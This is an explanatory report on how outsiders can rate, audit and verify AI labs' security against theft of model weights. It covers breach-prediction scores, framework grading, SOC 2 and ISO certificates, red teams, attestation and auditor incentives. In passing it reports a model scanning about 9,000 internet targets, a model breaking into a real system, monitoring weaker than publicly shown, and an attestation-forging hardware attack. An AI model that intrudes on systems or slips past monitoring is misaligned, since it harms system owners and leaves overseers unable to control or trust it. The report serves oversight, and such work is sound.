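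Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether outside data alone could predict which organisations would suffer a security incident. They collected 258 measurements for each organisation. Five were types of misconfiguration, such as website certificates that browsers do not trust. 180 were daily counts, over 60 days, of the organisation's addresses on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning other networks. They derived 72 more from how those counts changed over time. The last measurement was the size of the organisation's network.

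The researchers matched these measurements to more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. They trained a statistical model on the earlier half and tested it on the later half. It flagged 90 percent of the organisations that had an incident and 10 percent of those with none on record. A stricter threshold lowered those rates to about 80 percent and 5 percent.

When the researchers tested each group of measurements separately, those tracking changes over time predicted incidents best. They measure how quickly an organisation cleans up after an infection and how often it returns. Untrusted certificates were the most informative type of misconfiguration. A bad certificate is a sign that nobody is looking after the system, even if it doesn't give a hacker a way in.

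The results are impressive, but they cover the wrong kind of attack for judging a lab. The researchers left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders, and they did not aim to predict targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. In the largest of their three incident databases, 368 of the cases they used were attacks on web applications and 16 were espionage. They also had to treat organisations with no reported incident as safe, although many incidents never become public.

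The researchers checked the model against five of the biggest breaches of 2014, and it would have flagged four. Home Depot scored exactly 0.85, the threshold for a warning, and Target fell just below it at 0.84. For the JP Morgan Chase breach, they scored a hosting company that the bank used.

The US National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security funded this research, but two of its authors had ties to QuadMetrics, a security analytics company. Evidence on the commercial scores comes from companies with a more direct interest in the result. SecurityScorecard told its conference audience that its model proved a link between its grades and breaches. S&P Global had partnered with BitSight to offer investors measures based on BitSight's ratings. It found that the ratings predict breaches, and that a breached company's shares underperform by an average of 0.44 percentage points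 over the next ten days.

Bitsight lists insurers among its users. Insurers lose money if they rely on a useless score, so their use of Bitsight is some evidence that its ratings work. But an insurer only needs scores to be right on average across many customers.

### Why most warnings can be false alarms

A model that predicts 90 percent of breaches can still be wrong about most of the companies it flags. Suppose it rates 1,000 companies, of which 50 will have a breach in the next year. It flags 45 of those 50, along with 95 (10 percent) of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged companies, or about 32 percent, will have a breach.

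The share depends heavily on how common breaches are, which statisticians call the base rate.

| Companies that will have a breach | Share of flagged companies that will | Share of unflagged companies that will |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |

False alarms matter more here than missed breaches. Liu and colleagues' best combined result was 88 percent detection with 4 percent false alarms. At a base rate of 5 percent, that would raise the share of correct warnings to 54 percent, even though the model would miss slightly more breaches.

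The 32 percent figure is still very useful to an insurer. A flagged company is about 55 times as likely to be breached as an unflagged one, so the insurer can charge it more without knowing which of the 140 will be breached. But a government deciding whether one particular lab can protect a dangerous model cannot average out its errors across 140 companies.

A good score is also less reassuring about a lab than about an ordinary company. Suppose insiders or spies commit half of all thefts from labs and leave no trace a scan could detect. The model would flag the victims of those thefts only as often as it flags safe labs, 10 percent of the time, so its overall detection rate would fall to 50 percent. At a base rate of 5 percent, about 2.8 percent of unflagged labs would then have a theft, nearly five times the figure in the table.

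### What a scan can see of a lab

Outside searches can find serious problems at AI companies. In November 2025 the cloud security firm Wiz published the results of a search for leaked passwords, keys and other credentials at the private companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent AI businesses that includes Anthropic. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified leaks on the code-sharing site GitHub at 65 percent of the companies it examined. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) names the researchers as Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy.

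Berkovich and McCarthy searched more thoroughly than an ordinary scan does. Programmers who delete a key from their code often leave it in the project's history, so the two read old versions, deleted copies and automated logs. They also identified employees and searched their personal accounts. One company had a leak even though it had no public code of its own and only 14 members on the site.

In a deleted copy of a project, Wiz found a credential that gave access to about 1,000 of one company's private models. Keys belonging to the company's employees exposed the training data for many of its models. Wiz did not name the company, whose models may have been worth far less than a leading lab's. Still, the case shows that an outsider can sometimes find a route to a company's models without breaking into anything.

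Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply. This may be more worrying than the leaks, because any large team of programmers will make mistakes, and a company that ignores warnings will be slow to correct them. Wiz sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but it can't easily exaggerate whether a leaked key works.

Scans are much less informative about how a lab protects its most valuable files. The table applies them to incidents and defences described earlier.

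| Incident or defence | Could an outside scan detect it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's searchable store of unpublished files, 2026 | Yes, since anyone could open it |
| Linwei Ding's uploads from Google | No, since an authorised employee made them |
| The theft from OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Only if the hacker used a weakness visible from outside |
| Two-person approval for access to weights | No |
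| A limit on outbound data | No |
| Weights on a network with no outside connection | No, since there is nothing to scan |

The last row is awkward for the raters because, as a lab moves its weights onto isolated networks, its score depends more and more on the websites and email servers still visible from outside, which have little to do with the weights.

Findings can also count against the wrong company. During one of Irregular's 2026 tests, an Anthropic model scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet. Rating services treat unexpected scanning as a sign of infection. If one had noticed the scan, it would probably have marked down whoever had registered the address it came from, such as Irregular or a cloud provider.

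### Disputes and gaming

Companies that lose business because of a low score want to know how the rater arrived at it. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* call for rating companies to be sufficiently open about their methods and the types of data they use. Bitsight (2026) helped write these principles and bases its method on them.

A company can challenge a finding, for example by showing that a badly configured server belongs to somebody else. According to Bitsight's *Integrity marks a true security ratings authority*, Bitsight staff took an average of four business days in 2023 to settle disputes about who owned an asset and six to settle disputes about findings. An internal board hears appeals and publishes summaries of its cases. The scoring algorithm is proprietary, so a company cannot fully check how its rating was calculated.

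Keeping part of the method secret makes a score harder to game, but a company can still use the published part to raise its score. A lab could hire a contractor to renew its certificates, close its open ports and correct its email settings within a few weeks, though evidence of infections is harder to remove. These fixes are worth making, but in the data from 2013 and 2014, the faults predicted breaches partly because they were signs of general neglect. A company that fixes them only to improve its score may be just as careless elsewhere, and the score will then be a weaker predictor of breaches.

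Liu and colleagues tested a different kind of manipulation, in which someone corrupts the model's training data. Falsely labelling 20 percent of the unaffected organisations as victims made the model's predictions only slightly worse. We can learn little from that result about companies that clean up whatever the raters measure.

Publishing these scores gives capable thieves little help, because they can run the same scans. A less skilled criminal might use a list of scores to choose a target, but a lab would not prevent this by withholding information about its defences, because the raters don't rely on that information.

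### Grading what labs publish

The second kind of rating covers policies that scanners can't detect, but the raters have to rely on the labs' own descriptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks in which 12 companies explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria, each scored from 0 to 100 percent, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first overall with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

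AI Lab Watch (2025), a website, scored seven companies on their safety practices, including how well they were preparing for extreme security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collects evidence on 37 indicators and sends the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A+ to F.

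| Company | Security measures in its framework (SaferAI) | Preparation for extreme security (July 2025) | Grade for safety framework (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Microsoft | 49% | 0% | Not rated |
| Anthropic | 40% | 3% | B− |
| OpenAI | 40% | 0% | C+ |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | C− |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | D |

The columns differ because they measure different things. Microsoft described its security measures fairly well, but AI Lab Watch gave the company no credit for preparing to stop the strongest attackers. Google DeepMind had the highest score in that category, at only 5 percent.

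None of the columns measures how hard it would be to steal a model. Amazon came first in SaferAI's comparison because its framework spends nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses. Naming these widely used standards does no harm, but good encryption would not stop an employee with permission to read the weights from stealing them. xAI scored zero because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Its security may be poor, or it may just have left out the details.

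SaferAI also scored how clearly each company defined the security it was aiming for. The Emirati company G42 received 90 percent for a standard that would make even state-sponsored thieves highly unlikely to obtain its model. No leading lab claims to have reached that standard. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Google DeepMind received 75 percent for using RAND's security levels, although its framework adopts only RAND's goals and principles, not the specific measures RAND lists.

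Anthropic probably lost marks because of where it published its security details. The researchers marked it down for describing its ASL-3 security only in broad terms, but they assessed only frameworks. They did not consider Anthropic's separate ASL-3 report, which describes two-party approval and limits on outbound data. The rule was sensible because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a report may describe security at only one moment.

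The researchers acknowledge most of these problems. They warn that their method may underrate a company with strong defences but few documents, and overrate one that writes good promises but breaks them. They add that outsiders cannot tell these companies apart without independent audits.

The AI Safety Index covers the protection of weights even less. It gives no separate grade for security, and the Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights because they rarely disclose it. Security against theft counts mainly as one of three parts of an indicator called "risk treatment", with safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. If the experts weighted everything equally, that indicator would make up a quarter of one of six areas, and security a third of that, or about 1.4 percent of the overall grade. Going from the worst possible security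 to the best would then raise a lab's grade by about 0.06 points on a scale that runs to 4.3.

Small differences in the grades mean little. OpenAI's grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* fell from C+ in December 2025 to C the following July, but its score dropped by only 0.03 points. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators and a new member to the panel, and either change could account for a drop that small.

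### What the grades achieve

Even so, graders make it harder for companies to weaken their promises unnoticed. SaferAI compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards had disappeared between February and August 2025. A similar comparison would also have drawn attention to how Anthropic changed its wording about "sophisticated" insiders in May 2025.

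The grades attract publicity too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the July index and listed which companies had moved up or down and which had failed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework in April. The index may not have prompted that framework, since new laws require such documents.

Those laws make the wording of a framework more important. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives company lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. Graders mark vague promises down, which gives companies a reason to be specific.

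Comparisons also show what is possible, so a lab that calls a commitment impractical has to explain why a competitor has already made it. SaferAI calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best-scoring passage on each criterion from the other companies' frameworks.

Graders could learn more about security by asking for figures that labs can safely publish, such as how many people can access the model weights and how many of the faults found by testers are still unfixed. These figures would be more informative than the name of an encryption standard. Five of the nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answered the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, and the institute could add questions like these.

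## Verifying a lab's security claims without publishing the details

A lab's own description isn't enough to show outsiders whether it meets SL3. Someone first has to turn SL3 into a list of testable requirements. RAND's original measures were not such a list, but speakers at a NIST workshop presented a RAND standard for SL3 in July 2026. An examiner then has to check whether the lab applies the controls everywhere it keeps its weights, and whether they would stop the attackers SL3 is meant for. Whether the lab meets SL3 can also change after the examination.

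### What certificates test

Business customers usually ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Anthropic and OpenAI have both.

Accounting firms write SOC 2 reports using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria are general, such as restricting access to systems, and each company chooses its own controls to meet them. For a Type 1 report, the accountants assess whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, they also check whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, by interviewing staff and examining samples of records. Customers normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report.

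ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages security. The company assesses its risks, selects controls and explains why it has left out any of the 93 listed in the standard. A certification body audits this work, issues a certificate valid for three years and returns annually for a shorter check.

Neither scheme specifies which attackers the defences must stop, so a lab that has prepared only for ordinary criminals could pass both. The lab also decides which systems the examination covers. OpenAI's SOC 2 report, for instance, covers its API and the business versions of ChatGPT, but an unreleased model may be on a research cluster that no customer uses.

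Sampling limits what the accountants can find. Suppose staff requested access to the weights 2,000 times in a year, and 20 requests went through without a second approval. An accountant who examines 25 requests has about a 22 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20, and would have to examine about 280 for a 95 percent chance. Sampling requests also can't detect a thief who copied the weights without making one.

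Certificates are still useful for detecting neglect. A lab that could not get one would probably not meet SL3, but a certificate is only weak evidence that a lab does.

### Hired attackers and government inspectors

A hired team of attackers can test whether a lab's controls work, but a failed break-in is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose an observer thinks a lab's security is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the team would break in 5 percent of the time if it is strong and 50 percent of the time if it is weak. A successful break-in would lower the probability that the security is strong to 9 percent, while a failed one would raise it only to 66 percent.

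A lab can also make its security look better than it is by hiring a mediocre team to test it, or by giving a good team only two weeks and a short list of permitted methods. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for the most demanding attack tests second in cost-effectiveness among all priorities. Three of the people who wrote the paper work for Irregular, which sells such tests.

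There is no agreed test for SL4 or SL5. A hired team cannot lawfully bribe an engineer or threaten a technician's family, and it lacks a state's collection of unknown software flaws. A lab can partly make up for this by giving the team what a state might have obtained, such as an engineer's account and control of one server, and asking it to get the weights out. This tests the inner layers of defence but not how hard it would be to recruit the engineer.

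Governments know more about how foreign states attack, and some already inspect private companies. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines contractors that hold classified material and rates their security from "superior" to "unsatisfactory". In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied how countries could check one another's AI projects. They thought physical inspections could begin immediately, while most of the technical methods they considered needed years of research. They also recommended interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which would help establish facts that are rarely written down, such as what a night-shift technician does when a colleague has forgotten a badge.

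But one government's verdict won't convince everybody. Foreign customers may suspect the government of favouring its own companies, and the public may learn as little about the inspections as it has about the White House's unpublished framework for testing models.

### Audits with deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, examine labs using extensive non-public information. The auditors would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Model theft falls under information security, one of four types of risk they would cover.

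The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. An audit of a single product could miss a copy of the weights on another system. Auditors could interview staff and inspect records of how the company makes decisions, trains models and uses its computing power.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at the lower levels depend more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge particular systems, while those at the higher levels assume less and examine more of the organisation. An AAL-4 audit could rule out any deception serious enough to change its conclusions.

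Suppose a lab gives its auditor a list of twelve places where it stores weights. An auditor working at a low level might examine those twelve. One working at a higher level would also look for locations missing from the list by comparing it with purchase records, network traffic and what engineers say in interviews.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that all developers of advanced AI start at AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, but do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

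Assurance levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, which measure how strong a lab's defences are. An AAL-2 audit might establish fairly reliably that a lab is only at SL2. Another lab might have SL4 defences that nobody has examined beyond AAL-1, so outsiders would be relying heavily on the company's word.

### Attestation, and how Apple uses it

Examiners can't watch thousands of servers every day. Attestation lets a machine produce cryptographic evidence of what software it is running, which another computer can check automatically. It usually works like this:

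1. The manufacturer puts a private key in a protected part of the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts up, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software. Changing one character of the software produces a completely different fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its private key, together with something that shows the signature is recent, such as a random number that the checker has just sent.
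4. The checker verifies the signature and the certificate, then compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.

Apple built its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, around this idea. The service handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server's fingerprint appears in a public log that Apple can add entries to but cannot secretly remove them from. The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.

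Apple promised to publish the software for every entry in the log within 90 days. It has also released some of the source code and a tool for running the server software on a Mac. It offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Outside researchers can therefore examine the software, and each phone can check that the server is running a published version.

A lab could use attestation without publishing its software. An auditor could examine the program that controls access to the weights and record its fingerprint, and the lab's servers could prove every day that they were still running that version. The lab could also encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to servers with an approved fingerprint, so the same check would protect the weights. The lab should probably give the fingerprints to the auditor rather than the public. Nobody can reconstruct a program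 from its fingerprint, but a thief could compare the fingerprints with those of known Linux versions and identify any outdated version the lab was still running.

Attestation has several blind spots:

- **Flawed software.** A server can prove that it is running the approved program even if the program has a serious flaw.
- **Missing machines.** If 10,000 servers provide evidence, that doesn't rule out a copy of the weights on another machine.
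- **People.** Software can require two approvals, but no chip can show whether the second approver read the request. Linwei Ding copied Google's secrets using an ordinary notes application on his work laptop.
- **Buildings.** Someone with access to the hardware may be able to extract the key that makes the evidence trustworthy.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated the last problem in October 2025 with an attack called TEE.fail. Using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted attestation keys from Intel processors that had passed the manufacturer's checks. Someone with such a key can forge evidence that a machine is secure. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by well-resourced states, and discussed enclosures that would destroy a chip if anybody tampered with it.

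Apple tries to protect its hardware by photographing the components in detail, sealing each server with a tamper switch and having an outside observer monitor the process. These checks still rely on people to vouch for the machines. Users also have to trust Apple's certificates, because Apple both designs the chips and runs the service. A lab using NVIDIA chips has less of this problem, because a company other than the lab issues the certificates.

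### What inside access has revealed

METR has done the best-known recent work using labs' private information. It has mostly examined whether AI models might act dangerously or speed up research, rather than whether someone could steal them, but its findings show how much a public account can leave out.

In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR then published an updated review, which anticipated changes by Anthropic, alongside the original. Publishing both versions let readers see what the company's response had changed.

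Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the next report in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, but they thought the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

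METR's reviewers had read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have agreed with METR about the overall risk but been too confident in the monitoring.

METR's review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and METR did not inspect the company's systems. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. If reading a fuller version of the report could make Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, a direct inspection might reveal more.

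For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic provided the unredacted report and extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) points out that the private report was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and noting that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A lab's public statements about security could mislead in the same way if, for example, the lab said it knew of no theft while privately doubting that its logs would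 have recorded one.

Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting material for METR in August found test transcripts that the company's July search had missed. The transcripts showed a fourth case, from January, of a model breaking into a real system. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

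In October, Anthropic began giving METR much greater access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its right to block publication. It can still redact certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture, but METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

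### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

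| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards; try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due, and each company sets its own standards, so six auditors could measure six labs against different lists. None of the dated commitments mentions the theft of model weights.

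The accord also does not define what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or limit the audit to a few questions and let customers mistake a good result for a general endorsement. Desai's firm sells audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is correct. A lab could keep every promise in the table without anyone checking how it protects its weights.

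### Who pays the auditors, and who checks them?

Most companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may worry that a harsh verdict will lose them a client. A company can also approach several firms until it finds a lenient one. If each auditor has a 25 percent chance of passing a weak lab, a weak lab that tries three and publishes only the best result has a 58 percent chance of a pass.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely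 report that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also reduced their emissions.

Labs could pay into a fund and let an independent body assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for research into other ways of paying auditors, and for rules that would stop companies from shopping around for auditors. They also want waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. These rules may be hard to apply at first because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked with the labs.

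Social and operational ties, as well as money, can make an evaluator dependent on a lab. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was still too close to Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted lab staff.

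Gyges added that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR's critical findings suggest that it can disagree with Anthropic in public, though they don't show what would happen if METR wanted to publish something far more damaging.

### Auditors as a new way in

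An auditor's notes may be the best guide to a lab's weaknesses outside the lab itself. If one firm audits five labs, a state could learn about the weaknesses of all five by breaking into one smaller company. Outside firms can also cause incidents by accident, as Irregular did with its misconfigured tests.

To reduce the risk, auditors can work at the lab, on its computers, and take away only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise documents too sensitive to share directly. Auditors can check who has permission to copy the weights without having that permission themselves. The lab should also treat auditors as insiders and monitor them as closely as its own staff.

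### Verdicts that go out of date

An auditor's conclusion can be correct when published and become false soon afterward. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each day that some change at the lab, such as a new supplier or a hurried software update, makes the conclusion false. The probability that it is still true falls to 64 percent after 90 days and 16 percent after a year.

Labs can also overlook a failed safeguard for a long time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then revised an earlier risk rating. An annual audit of the classifiers' design could have passed them while the gap was open.

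Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding if any of those assumptions no longer holds. They propose regular reviews of slow-changing areas such as management, extra reviews after major incidents or releases, and automated checks of settings that change daily. Attestation could provide some of the automated checks, but a lab would also have to tell its auditor about changes that hardware cannot detect, such as the departure of half its security team.

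### What an auditor could publish

Auditors can give a lab's board a full report and publish a shorter summary. The table shows what a summary might contain for an imaginary lab that has passed an SL3 audit.

| Statement in the summary | What readers learn | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|
| We used the July 2026 standard for SL3 and worked at the lab from 1 March to 30 April 2027. An independent fund paid us. | What "passed" means, when it was true and who paid | Nothing useful |
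| We examined every place where the lab told us it stores weights, including rented servers. We did not search for others or examine the protection of research secrets. | How far the auditor relied on the lab, and what is missing | Little, provided that the locations stay secret |
| We gave testers an engineer's account. In 30 days, they could not copy the weights. | Whether the controls worked in practice | A hint that one stolen account is not enough |
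| We found 14 serious faults. The lab has repaired all of them, and we have checked the repairs. | That the auditor found real problems and the lab fixed them | Little, because the faults no longer exist |
| The lab removed two passages about its alarms from this summary. They do not affect our conclusion. | Whether the secrecy hides bad news | Only that the lab has alarms |
| This verdict expires on 31 October 2027, or earlier if the lab moves its weights to another cloud provider. | When to stop relying on it | Nothing useful |

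The statement about redactions follows an existing practice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Such a statement is short and cannot help a thief, but it is credible only if the lab cannot change it.

A failed audit is harder to publish because announcing that a lab does not meet SL3 may prompt criminals to try to break in before the lab can fix the problem. But if auditors publish only good results, labs can hide bad ones. An auditor could set a fixed deadline, like those used for disclosing software flaws. It would tell the lab's board and a regulator immediately, then publish the verdict after 90 days whether or not the lab had finished its repairs. The published verdict could leave out the location and nature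 of any remaining faults.

Some problems will take much longer than 90 days to fix. A lab whose chips are vulnerable to a spy with physical access may have to wait years for better ones. In that case, the auditor could name the kind of attacker the lab cannot stop, as Anthropic already does in its risk reports, without describing how the attacker would get in.
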